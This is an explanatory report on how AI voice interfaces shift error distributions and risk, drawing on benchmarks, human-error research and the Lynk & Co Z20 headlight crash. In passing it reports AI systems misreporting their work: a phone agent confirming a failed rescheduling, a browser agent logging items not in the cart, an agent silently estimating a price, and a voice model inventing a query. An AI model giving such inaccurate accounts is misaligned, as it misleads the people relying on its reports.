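# Does an AI Voice Interface Change a System's Risk or Only Its Errors?

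## What changes when a machine is commanded by voice

An AI voice interface lets a person operate a machine by talking. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns the spoken request into a command that the machine's software can carry out. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home are household examples, and carmakers are testing similar interfaces in cars. This report uses *AI interface* for any interface in which a language model turns a person's request, spoken or written, into a command for the machine. The machine usually also keeps its older controls, such as switches, touchscreens, keyboards and typed commands, which make up its *manual interface*.

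Someone who wants a bedroom at sixteen degrees Celsius can turn the thermostat's dial, enter the number in a phone app, or say "set the bedroom to sixteen". The heating receives the same instruction each time. In Home Assistant, an open-source program for running household devices, that instruction consists of a target and a temperature, according to *Set thermostat target temperature*. An automatic script can also issue it.

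On one view, voice control changes very little. People could already set the thermostat to sixteen degrees, or thirty, by hand, so voice adds no new way for the house to come to harm. It only replaces one set of errors, such as pressing the wrong number, with another, such as the software getting a word wrong. The design of Home Assistant gives this view some support. According to its developer documentation, a language model connected through its standard interface gets the same capabilities and devices as the older built-in assistant, and it cannot perform administrative tasks. The owner also decides which devices the model can reach.

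The opposing view is that AI makes new kinds of errors, which precautions designed for people will miss. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human errors are fairly easy to anticipate. People go wrong at the edges of what they know, more often when tired or distracted, and they often admit ignorance. A language model's errors, they write, come at seemingly random times, and the model expresses them with the same confidence as its correct answers. They concede some similarities. For example, rewording a question can drastically change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers in opinion polls. An essay on the technology blog om.co (2026) adds that a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it wherever it runs, while one person's error usually stays local.

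Within this second view, Schneier and Sanders mostly emphasize weirdness. Their example is a model that might propose that cabbages eat goats, which anyone would notice. But a command to cool the wrong bedroom is far less odd and therefore harder to notice. It is a *plausible error*, a wrong output that fits the context well enough to pass a quick check. Weird errors and plausible errors call for different precautions, and which kind an AI interface produces depends on how the system processes speech before the machine acts.

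### From speech to action

Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* lists four stages: wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. In the first stage, a program listens for a fixed phrase and ignores everything else. Once it detects the phrase, a speech recogniser transcribes what follows. Another component has to judge when the speaker has finished. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of telephone agents, notes that this component sometimes splits one sentence into two or three messages.

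The language model receives the transcript, a description of the functions it may call and, in a house, a list of the rooms and devices. It chooses a function, here "set temperature", and fills in the *arguments*, which are the values the function needs (the room and the temperature). Ordinary software then runs the function and returns a result, and the model writes a reply, which a synthetic voice reads out.

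A voice system can get "Set the bedroom to sixteen" wrong in two ways. In a *misrecognition*, the recogniser gets the words wrong, for example by transcribing "sixteen" as "sixty". In a *misinterpretation*, the transcript is correct but the model gets the meaning wrong, for example by choosing the wrong bedroom in a house with two.

A system may refuse one mistaken command and carry out another. Since 2024, Home Assistant has checked every requested temperature against the thermostat's minimum and maximum, according to *Climate entity now validates temperature provided in action calls* (2024). In the user-forum thread *Thermostat temperature range*, a script requests four degrees and gets the message "Accepted range is 7 to 35". The check would also refuse sixty. This is an *interlock*, a fixed rule in the system that refuses a command in a dangerous or impossible state, whoever or whatever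 sends it. The interlock would still allow a command to set the wrong bedroom to sixteen degrees, because that command is valid.

Tests of language models suggest that these valid-looking errors are common. Mishra and colleagues had seven models handle simulated service calls, with the callers' words supplied as text. Six of the seven earned between 82 and 89 percent of the available points for calling the right function, but only 65 to 78 percent for supplying the right argument values. The range for reaching the state the caller had asked for was 42 to 73 percent. The models ran with their reasoning switched off or turned down, and stronger ones have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current products can do. The order of the scores is more useful than their levels. It is also some evidence against the claim that AI errors fall at random, since the errors in this task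 were concentrated in the argument values.

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the same models requests with known correct answers, once as text and once as synthetic speech. Accuracy was 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech across the three models they compared. When they kept the requests as text but made the wording vague, accuracy fell by 14.9 points for one model and 24.6 for another. Neither figure transfers directly to a household, because synthetic voices are easier to recognise than real ones, and the researchers made the requests vague on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often people talk that way. Still, misheard words are probably a smaller problem for a household than vague requests. Among requests that a model handled correctly as text but wrongly as speech, the largest group of failures was wrong argument values: 57 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live,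 54 percent for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40 percent for Qwen3-Omni.

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two-bedroom problem with 10,000 generated spoken conversations about smart homes. Some are deliberately ambiguous, and the right response is to ask which room the person means. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, left the home in the correct state in 79.5 percent of turns. A program that never changed a device would have scored 71.6 percent, because so many turns called for a question or a refusal. Google's larger models most often failed by setting a wrong value. The openly downloadable models more often acted when no action was called for, or acted on the wrong device. Chen and colleagues give an unlocked door and the wrong oven as examples of the possible consequences.

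Some newer models produce the function call directly from audio, without a transcript. Both kinds of error still occur. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes one such model that identified the requested action correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock". *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that another, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a recogniser and a language model in sequence, and that the two-part systems did better in background noise. The two-part systems also did better in *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), especially at filling in arguments, though Laskar and colleagues found differences of 1.5 points or less in either direction. Removing the transcript also removes the easiest way to tell afterwards whether the system got the words or the meaning wrong.

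A language model can also correct errors. Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) recommends one as a fallback for the simpler sentence matcher because it is good at interpreting misunderstood words. If the recogniser writes "set the bad room to sixteen", a matcher that needs an exact phrase will fail, but a language model will very likely infer the intended command.

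The spoken reply is the last step, and it can introduce an error of its own. Mishra and colleagues open with a caller who wants to reschedule a parcel delivery. The recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The model picks the right function, passes on the wrong number before the caller has agreed to the new date, receives an error message, and tells the caller that everything is confirmed. A model can also fail to speak. In their tests, GPT-5.2 produced no accompanying speech for 2,672 of its 2,765 function calls.

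### Whose error is a misinterpretation?

Psychologists were classifying human errors long before voice assistants existed. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about a thousand incidents, some from his own collection and others from earlier studies and official accident reports, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason sorts errors first by whether the person intended to act at all, and then by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a *slip* (a right intention carried out wrongly, such as pressing the neighbouring button) or a *lapse* (a step forgotten or left out). If the actions went as planned but missed their goal because the plan was wrong, the error is a *mistake*. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip,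 a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse, and a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient makes a mistake.

The cold second bedroom fits none of these neatly. The person intended the right thing and said what they meant to say, and the heating software did exactly what the command specified. The only failure was in turning the words into a command, a step the person had delegated to the model. This resembles a slip by the speaker, because a sound intention led to the wrong act. It also looks like a mistake by the model, because the plan was wrong but was carried out correctly.

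Aviation offers a precedent for counting a misunderstood voice command as a mistake. In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) classified pilots' incident reports by Norman's and Reason's categories and found that mistakes often followed a misunderstanding between pilot and air traffic controller about clearances and intentions. As with a voice command, one party was acting on its understanding of what the other intended.

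Norman's list contains a closer match, the *description error*. A person means to put the lid on the sugar bowl but puts it on a coffee cup with the same size opening, because their mental description of the act was too vague to single out one object. "The bedroom" is also too vague when a house has two. But the person with the lid knows which object they meant and can correct themselves on seeing the cup, whereas a language model that lacks the detail has to ask for it.

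The classification matters because it affects who can catch the error. Norman argued that a person detects a slip only when feedback reveals the gap between intention and act. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, observed that this comparison works well for slips and poorly for mistakes. Someone with a wrong plan checks the result against a wrong standard and finds nothing amiss. A speaker whose command is misinterpreted has the right standard, so they could catch the error as readily as a slip of their own if they could see the result. A person turning a dial gets that feedback from the dial, but a speaker, who may be in another room, relies on the interface's reply. They can catch the error from a reply such as "The guest bedroom is now set to sixteen", but not from "Done", which gives them nothing to compare with what they intended.

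### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Much of the disagreement between the two positions comes from running two ideas together. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a baby's room left cold overnight or a car at speed with its headlights off. *Risk* is the harm one should expect, which depends on how often errors lead into such states, how many of those errors somebody catches, and how bad the rest turn out to be. For a single command it can be written as a sum over every possible wrong action *e*:

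**Expected harm per command = Σ p(e) × (1 − d(e)) × s(e)**

Here *p(e)* is the frequency of the wrong action *e*, measured as the share of commands that end in it. An interface's *error distribution* is the full set of these frequencies. *d(e)* is the chance that a person or an interlock catches the error in time, so 1 − *d(e)* is the chance of an *uncaught error*. The severity, *s(e)*, is the average harm from an uncaught error, in whatever unit suits the case, such as money, injuries or hours of discomfort. Multiplying the sum by the number of commands gives the total risk.

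The three terms correspond roughly to Alexander's three ways of managing error. Prevention lowers *p*, and detection raises *d*. A tolerant system spares its operator immediate and irreversible consequences, which lowers *s* or allows more time for detection. Keeping severity separate is also consistent with Reason's insistence that the outcome of an error depends far more on circumstances than on psychology. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but an operator's wrong movement of a control at Chernobyl in 1986 was a necessary part of a catastrophe.

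To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a household can make two errors, a wrong temperature and a wrong room. A wrong temperature does one unit of harm, and somebody notices it nine times in ten. A wrong room does ten units of harm, because the baby sleeps there.

| Interface | Wrong temperature, per 1,000 commands | Wrong room, per 1,000 commands | Wrong-room errors caught | Expected harm per 1,000 commands |
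|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 10 | 1 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Voice, reply is "Done" | 1 | 10 | 50% | 50.1 |
| Voice, reply names the room | 1 | 10 | 95% | 5.1 |

Each row has eleven errors per thousand commands and the same hazards. But the expected harm in the second row is about eight times as great as in the first, because the errors fall where they do more harm. In the third row, a more informative reply brings the voice interface's expected harm slightly below the app's. So the first position can be right that the machine has gained no new powers and still be wrong to conclude that the danger is unchanged. The second position isn't automatically right either, because an unfamiliar error distribution may be safer, and we can only tell from the numbers for a particular machine.

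### What else an interface can alter

The example held fixed much that a real change of interface might alter, including the protections already in place. Some of these are so ordinary that people rarely think of them as protections. A dial on the bedroom wall controls only that bedroom, so a person would have to walk into the wrong room to chill it by hand. A spoken command has no such constraint. Neither does a phone app, which is one reason to be careful about what "manual" means in any comparison.

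Interlocks still work when a machine is commanded by voice, but they may receive different commands. Suppose an operator says "sixteen", the recogniser writes "sixty", and the language model, which is given the permitted range, replaces it with a number within that range. If the model chooses sixteen, it corrects the error, but if it chooses twenty-six, it replaces a value that the range check would have refused with a wrong one that passes.

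A *confirmation step*, in which the system repeats a command for the person to approve before carrying it out, works only if it repeats the details that could be wrong. Hawaii's emergency alert software had a confirmation step in January 2018, when an employee sent out a false missile warning. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) recounts the US Federal Communications Commission's criticism that the sequence and wording were the same for drills and real alerts, and that one employee could both issue an alert and confirm it. That interface was manual and badly protected, but a voice assistant that asks "Shall I go ahead?" without naming the room the command applies to would have the same fault.

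A voice interface can also change how many commands are given and who gives them. If talking is easy enough that the household in the table adjusts its heating twice as often, the third row's expected harm rises to 10.2 units over the same period, against 6.0 for the app, even though each command is safer. Some of the extra commands may be unintended, because a voice system, unlike a dial, can act on a remark that wasn't meant as a command. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Rivian and Volkswagen Group Technologies, tested openly available models on spoken commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. The strongest audio model chose the right function for 92 percent of short direct orders such as "Open the trunk", but for only 42 percent of commands when a second person in the background said something that was also a valid command, and for 33 percent of hints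 such as "I'm freezing". Laskar and colleagues found a related weakness in Qwen3-Omni, which recognised 93 percent of the requests that required a function call but only 44 percent of those that required none.

Errors may also happen at the same time. The formula adds up averages, so its total is right even if a thousand errors happen on the same night, provided that together they do only a thousand times the harm of one. That is nearly true for cold bedrooms but may not be for vehicles on one road. *Correlated errors*, which occur together more often than chance would predict, also happen without AI. Reason describes British studies in which a small number of badly placed railway signals accounted for a very large proportion of the occasions when drivers passed a signal at danger. But different drivers made those errors on different days, and most drivers presumably stopped. If an update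 to a language model makes it match "the bedroom" to the wrong room, the same error can happen on the same evening in every house that has installed the update.

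## How often people catch their own errors

The household example depended heavily on how many errors people caught, but its catch rates were invented. Measured rates come mainly from psychology experiments from the 1980s and a few 2026 studies in which people checked the work of AI assistants. Alexander reviewed the earlier experiments before turning to airline pilots.

### Slips and mistakes in the laboratory

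Allwood (1984), in *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, asked 16 people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems, so that he could hear when they noticed something wrong. According to Alexander's summary, they noticed 69 percent of their errors. They caught 87 percent of *execution errors*, in which they used the right method but carried it out wrongly (close to slips), but only 52 percent of *solution-method errors*, in which they chose the wrong method (close to mistakes). They must have caught a still smaller share of the remaining errors, which included skipped steps, or the overall rate would have been higher than 69 percent.

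The participants recognised most of their execution errors suddenly, without looking for them. With solution-method errors, a vague suspicion about a strange result was slightly more common than sudden recognition. Routine checks, made without any suspicion of an error, uncovered only 2 percent of the execution errors and 5 percent of the solution-method errors. In an earlier experiment, Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, reported that people found 25 of their 56 errors, most often by noticing an extreme result. A wrong answer of ordinary size lacks this cue, which is the main reason to worry about plausible errors.

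Alexander also describes a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, which had a less clear result. Sixteen people searched a database while thinking aloud, and they caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86 percent. The researchers divided errors into *rule-based* ones, where someone applies a familiar procedure in the wrong situation, and *knowledge-based* ones, where someone works out a wrong solution to an unfamiliar problem. In the first condition, task complexity varied over four sessions. In the second, people looked for a different item in each session, but always in the same record.

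| Share of errors that people failed to catch | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 16% | 5% |
| Rule-based mistakes | 14% | 6% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 18% | 32% |

Only the 32 percent in the second condition clearly supports the common claim that mistakes are harder to catch than slips. The first condition doesn't, because its three shares are nearly equal, although the lowest belongs to a kind of mistake. Alexander nevertheless counts the experiment among those in which mistakes were harder to detect. In the first condition, people did catch different kinds of error in different ways. They recognised 72 percent of slips and lapses suddenly, but found 57 percent of knowledge-based mistakes by becoming suspicious of a result. Apparently people can catch a mistake about as often as a slip if the mistake's result looks odd.

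People discover errors in everyday life in more ways. Sellen (1990) asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they noticed it. By Alexander's figures, people noticed 39.5 percent of the errors from the outcome and 11.2 percent from the action itself. Another person had to step in for 15.6 percent. A *limiting function*, something in the environment that blocks the wrong action, revealed 7.6 percent. The other 26.2 percent were lapses, which people remembered through reminders. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen's article on nearly 600 such errors, groups the ways people notice their own errors into three categories: the action, the outcome and limiting functions. These findings don't show what share of all errors people catch, because people could report only errors that someone had noticed.

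### Who catches an airline pilot's errors

Alexander's own study has a similar gap. It drew on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator and NASA set up in 1975 to collect voluntary reports of incidents that could have compromised safety. Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports about commercial passenger flights and used the 245 that described a crew member's error and how it was discovered. Air traffic controllers had caught most of the errors of each type.

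| Who caught the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| The other crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

These figures appear to contradict the laboratory results, since pilots seem to have caught fewer of their slips than of their mistakes, but the reports are a selected sample. Pilots mostly report errors that have already led to a deviation, partly because reporting protects them from penalties for violations that a controller has seen. In one report, a captain understood a clearance to descend to 8,000 feet but accidentally entered 3,000. A captain who corrects this within a second has nothing to report. The slips in the sample are therefore mostly ones that the pilot didn't catch right away, and they make up only a fifth of it. The table shows who catches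 the errors that last long enough to matter, but we can't use it to estimate how often pilots catch their own errors.

People can make far more errors than they notice or report. In a hospital study by Barker (1962), which Alexander also summarises, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Barker extrapolated to about 51,000 errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports.

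The same selection may explain why limiting functions alerted the crews to only 5 of the 120 cockpit errors they caught themselves. When a system refuses a wrong entry at once, the crew seldom has an incident to report, so the statistics can greatly understate how much an interlock helps.

Alexander was surprised to find that pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors themselves, but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. The numbers are small, but they are further evidence against the idea that errors are hardest to notice when people are solving new problems. Alexander suggests that someone facing an unfamiliar problem is unsure of the answer and looks for signs of trouble, whereas someone following a well-established rule feels no need to. If that is right, confidence matters as much as the type of error in whether people catch their mistakes, and someone who has come to trust a voice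 assistant may check its work about as little as those pilots checked a familiar procedure.

Routine checks did help the crews, uncovering 31 percent of the errors they caught and nearly half of the lapses. Alexander describes these checks as required, and that requirement probably explains why they worked so much better than the spontaneous checks in Allwood's experiment. Few people at home follow a checklist after giving a thermostat a voice command.

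### What a person needs in order to notice

According to Alexander, catching an error after acting requires feedback about what happened, an expected result to compare it with, and someone or something to make the comparison. Drawing on Sellen's work, Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) add in *Prospective issues for error detection* that the person must also connect the surprising result with their own action. Someone who finds the guest room cold in the morning may blame the boiler without thinking of the command they gave the night before.

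With a manual control, part of the feedback comes from the person's own body. Blavier and colleagues note that typists can tell they have hit a wrong key without looking at the screen. They also describe reaction-time experiments in which the muscles of the wrong arm began to contract, but the participant corrected the movement before it became visible. These aborted errors were ten times as common as actual ones.

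When the system misinterprets a command, the speaker gets no warning of this kind, because they said what they meant to say. Only the result, an interlock or another person can then reveal the error. A misinterpretation is like a mistake in this respect. Blavier and colleagues explain that people can detect a mistake only through its outcome, because the action agrees with the plan.

But the speaker still knows what they wanted, which puts them closer to the position of an air traffic controller. A pilot who misunderstands a clearance can't notice the mistake, because the aircraft is doing what the pilot believes the controller asked for. The controller knows what the clearance was and can see what the aircraft does. In Alexander's sample, controllers caught 50 of the 90 mistakes for which a report identified who noticed.

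Whether the speaker, like the controller, catches the error then depends on seeing the result soon. A person who asks for the reading lamp and sees the ceiling light come on will almost certainly notice the error, but may not notice a bedroom cooling behind a closed door. In that case the speaker has only the spoken reply to go on. A reply that repeats the speaker's words is arguably worse than "Done", because it matches what the speaker expects even if the machine did something else. The reply needs to describe the command that the system carried out.

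People need less help noticing errors that produce strange results. In their 1996 article, Rizzo and colleagues argue that people don't always compare a result with a prior expectation, because the result itself can remind them of something that shows it's wrong. Someone who never had a number in mind still knows that a bedroom shouldn't be at sixty degrees, but that knowledge doesn't help them notice a setting of nineteen instead of sixteen. The article recommends showing results as early as possible, making different actions look or sound different, and keeping a log of what the system did. With a voice interface, a log would help the person in the cold guest room trace the problem to last night's command.

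Some evidence from cockpits suggests that visibility matters. Crew members on highly automated aircraft caught more of each other's errors (26 in 121 reports) than those on conventional aircraft (7 in 124). Alexander had expected them to catch fewer, because it would be harder to see what the other had entered. Alexander suggests that the additional displays of the target altitude may have helped, although crews who noticed too late may also have filed more reports.

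### Checking the work of AI assistants

The older experiments concern errors that people made themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI made on a person's behalf. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits programs. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

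Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail and had a comment pointing to the problem.

In 65 of the 71 cases participants did more than the required check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. These generic checks gave no feedback about the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing defect, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants did produce evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those the comparison failed and they didn't see what the evidence meant.

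Like Allwood's 52 percent, the 39 percent varied with the circumstances. It ranged from 8 percent for one task to 75 percent for another, and rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier programs did. Checking a program is also harder than checking which bedroom is cold, so people may catch more errors with a voice assistant. But the experiment may also overstate how often people catch errors in everyday use. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. If vigilance fades that quickly, people will probably be less alert with an assistant that goes wrong once in thousands of commands than in a laboratory where four of the six tasks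 contained a defect.

Experiments with an agent that operates a web browser are closer to giving commands. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. One participant ordered a pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. This is an example from a real system of the misleading reply described above. In another task, the agent had to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. It couldn't find the youth price in six attempts, so it estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

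In the second study, participants judged finished answers. They recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65 percent when a list showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the formats. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new interface. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, but confidence among people who wrongly accepted an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. More information about the agent's work can evidently reassure people without helping them catch its errors.

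Clarifying questions could have a similar side effect. An assistant that asks "Which bedroom?" prevents some misinterpretations, but the person may then assume it understood the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed written AI responses that contained planted errors. They pointed out the error in 30 percent of faulty responses when the AI had asked clarifying questions and in 38 percent when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the people who got questions, the rate was 23 percent for errors adjacent to a question and 37 percent for other errors, a statistically significant difference. Even after asking which bedroom, an assistant should probably name the room in its reply.

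The AI can also catch the person's errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with a team of AI agents. The person's errors were mostly slips, misread status information and inaccurate estimates. When the person gave the wrong data folder, the leading agent corrected it. It also spotted a value that was off by a factor of ten, which a language model can sometimes do and a dial can't. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the subordinate agents' errors in three experiments, and the agents caught many of the rest.

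Only two of the recent studies involved speech, and neither provides a catch rate for misinterpreted commands. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) describes a system for exploring network diagrams by talking to a language model. When a command called for an analysis that the system couldn't perform, the model tended to make up a plausible query instead of asking the user. The query ran without an error message, so the result could look correct. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) deals with misrecognition. Participants listened to a synthetic voice read back the recogniser's transcript, and changing the playback according to the recogniser's confidence score could help them notice errors. That would do little for a misinterpreted command, because the words were transcribed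 correctly and the score would probably be high.

### Thirteen uncaught errors against twenty-four

An interface that produces fewer errors can still leave more of them uncaught. Suppose people give a machine 100,000 commands by hand and one in 1,000 goes wrong, for a total of 100 errors. If they catch 87 percent, as Allwood's participants did with execution errors, 13 remain. Now suppose a voice interface halves the error rate to one in 2,000, for a total of 50 errors. If people catch only 52 percent of these, 24 remain, nearly twice as many as with manual commands.

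The error rates are illustrative, and applying the 52 percent to voice is an assumption. It comes from people who had chosen a wrong method themselves, whereas a speaker still knows what they wanted. Other catch rates give other answers:

| Catch rates taken from | Manual, caught | Manual, uncaught | Voice, caught | Voice, uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood: execution and solution-method errors | 87% | 13 | 52% | 24 |
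| Rizzo, first condition: slips and lapses, knowledge-based mistakes | 84% | 16 | 82% | 9 |
| Rizzo, second condition: the same types | 95% | 5 | 68% | 16 |
| Allwood's execution errors for both interfaces | 87% | 13 | 87% | 6.5 |
| Allwood's execution errors; silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues | 87% | 13 | 39% | 30 |

Voice does better than manual control in two rows of the table and worse in three, although the error rates don't change between rows. At these rates, and with 87 percent of manual errors caught, voice leaves fewer errors uncaught if people catch more than 74 percent of voice errors. They will probably catch that many when the wrong lamp lights up in front of them, but they may not when the error happens in a bedroom behind a closed door and the voice interface replies "Done". If they caught only 52 percent there, the voice interface would have to make fewer than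 about one error in 3,700 commands to do better than the dial, assuming that uncaught errors are equally serious with both.

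## The car that switched off its headlights

On 25 February 2026, a driver in China was on an unlit highway at night in a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric crossover from a Geely group brand. The driver asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading light, and every light inside and outside the car went out, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The driver noticed the error at once and tried to turn the headlights back on by voice, but this failed and the car hit a guardrail. Nobody was injured.

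*Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) cites a dashcam video of the crash on the Chinese social network Weibo and a post by Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive, confirming what happened. In the video, the occupants seem to be talking normally just after the crash.

### Conflicting accounts

In most reports, the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) describes a passenger who triggered it by accident. The difference affects how quickly the driver could have reacted. A driver who has just asked for a light to go off can connect the darkness with that request. If a passenger spoke, the driver may at first have suspected an electrical fault.

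Accounts of the wording differ too. In City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026), the driver asked to "turn off the reading light" and the software, Flyme Auto 2.0, took this as "turn off all lighting". A March report by Internet Info Agency gives the request as "turn off all reading lights" and the result as "turn off all vehicle lights", which differ by one word. The news reports call the error a misinterpretation, but it was a misrecognition if the speech recogniser lost the word "reading", and only the car's log could settle which it was.

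It is also unknown whether a language model was involved. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* warns of AI misinterpreting ambiguous requests, and Ismail notes that many carmakers now use AI to recognize speech and interpret its meaning, but neither identifies the component that chose the command in the Z20. A simpler program that matches phrases to a list could have made the same error, for instance by treating any request containing "light" and "off" as a request to turn off all the lights. The crash is therefore good evidence about controlling a car by voice, but weaker evidence about language models.

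### Why a misunderstood command became a crash

The misunderstanding would have been a small nuisance in a parked car, but it became dangerous at speed because the Z20 had no interlock to keep the headlights on. Gasgoo describes the missing part as a "safety gate" between the voice system and the lights. Before carrying out a command, the software would check the car's speed and whether it is dark, then block a dangerous combination or require a second confirmation. Gasgoo says this gate isn't technically difficult to build.

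The third failure came after the headlights went out, and accounts of it differ. According to InsideEVs, the driver asked for the headlights again and the system replied that the "operation could not be completed". Internet Info Agency reports that the assistant didn't respond to repeated attempts to wake it. These would be different faults, because an assistant that returns an error message has at least detected speech, but both could have happened within a few seconds. If InsideEVs is right, the car carried out the dangerous command and rejected the one that would have corrected it, which is the reverse of what an interlock does.

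Drivers could restore the lights manually, but few would have worked out how in time. Z20 owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash and had worked around it by pulling and holding the high-beam lever. Some then had to restart the system to get normal lighting back. An earlier report by Internet Info Agency describes the driver as panicked and unable to restore the lights promptly. A driver who spends five seconds searching for a control at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in the dark. Lei Wen, a lawyer, told Gasgoo that the maker's liability could depend on whether it had given owners adequate instructions for the physical controls.

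The driver almost certainly noticed that something was wrong, but also needed a working control within reach to reverse the error in time. Feedback that would have been ample for a bedroom thermostat was of little use here because the time between error and harm was so short.

Better speech understanding would have made the crash less likely, but it can't replace an interlock. Even the strongest audio model in Pahwa and colleagues' tests sometimes got short, direct commands wrong. Very few such errors would involve headlights, and current products may do better. Still, carmakers sell so many cars that a rare misunderstanding will eventually happen on a dark road.

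The crash also complicates the contrast between weird and plausible errors, because this one was both. "All lights" is close to "reading lights", so a check that considered only the words might well have let the error through. But switching off all the lights on a dark highway is absurd, and no human passenger would have done it. The software could have detected the absurdity from the car's speed and the time of day, without understanding any language.

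### A fix for voice only

Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that Mu Jun apologised on Weibo on the evening of 26 February and announced that Lynk & Co had already sent out a software update. Drivers of a moving Z20 can now switch off the headlights only by hand.

A Z20 can still travel at night without headlights if someone switches them off manually, as it could before anyone gave it a voice command. This fits the view that voice control added no new hazard. But Lynk & Co removed the voice command and kept the manual control, which makes sense only if the company thought a spoken command was more likely to be wrong or harder to undo.

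There are good reasons to think both. A person who turns off a reading light by hand is unlikely to touch the headlight control instead, but the spoken requests for the two may differ by only one word. As in the household example, changing the interface moves some errors to where they do more harm. Manual errors also tend to be easier to correct. Someone who turns a headlight knob the wrong way can turn it back without looking, whereas the Z20's driver had to rely on the voice system that had just failed.

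This reasoning is weaker for a touchscreen, where the icons for the reading light and the headlights may be next to each other in one menu. A tap is also a manual command, and if the Z20 still accepts it while moving, a slip of the finger could turn off the headlights too, though the driver would at least have the right menu open.

The update prevents a spoken command from switching the headlights off. Drivers lose almost nothing by this, because they have hardly any reason to switch them off on a highway. But this change alone wouldn't fix the spoken command to switch them back on, or make the manual control easier to find.

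Some people thought the company had responded too lightly. Global Times quotes a complaint that such a basic safety flaw "should never have occurred". Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that Lynk & Co issued the update without a formal recall, though some experts wanted one for transparency. A recall would probably have been slower, and a car with this fault is dangerous every night until it is fixed. But a company that can update its cars' lighting controls within a day can also introduce a fault that quickly.

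### Other cars, same command

After the crash, owners of other cars tried similar commands. Internet Info Agency collected some of the results, which differed widely between brands.

| Car | Response to a spoken request for lights off while driving |
|---|---|
| Zeekr models | "Turn off all lights" switched off the headlights |
| Deepal S05 | The same request switched off the exterior lights |
| XPeng | Possible only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |
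| Xiaomi | Refused unless the car was in Park |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |

Owners of other Lynk & Co models also told Gasgoo that their cars refused the request while in Drive. These were informal tests, and a software update could have changed any of the results a week later. But they do show that carmakers knew how to prevent the error, since several had already done so.

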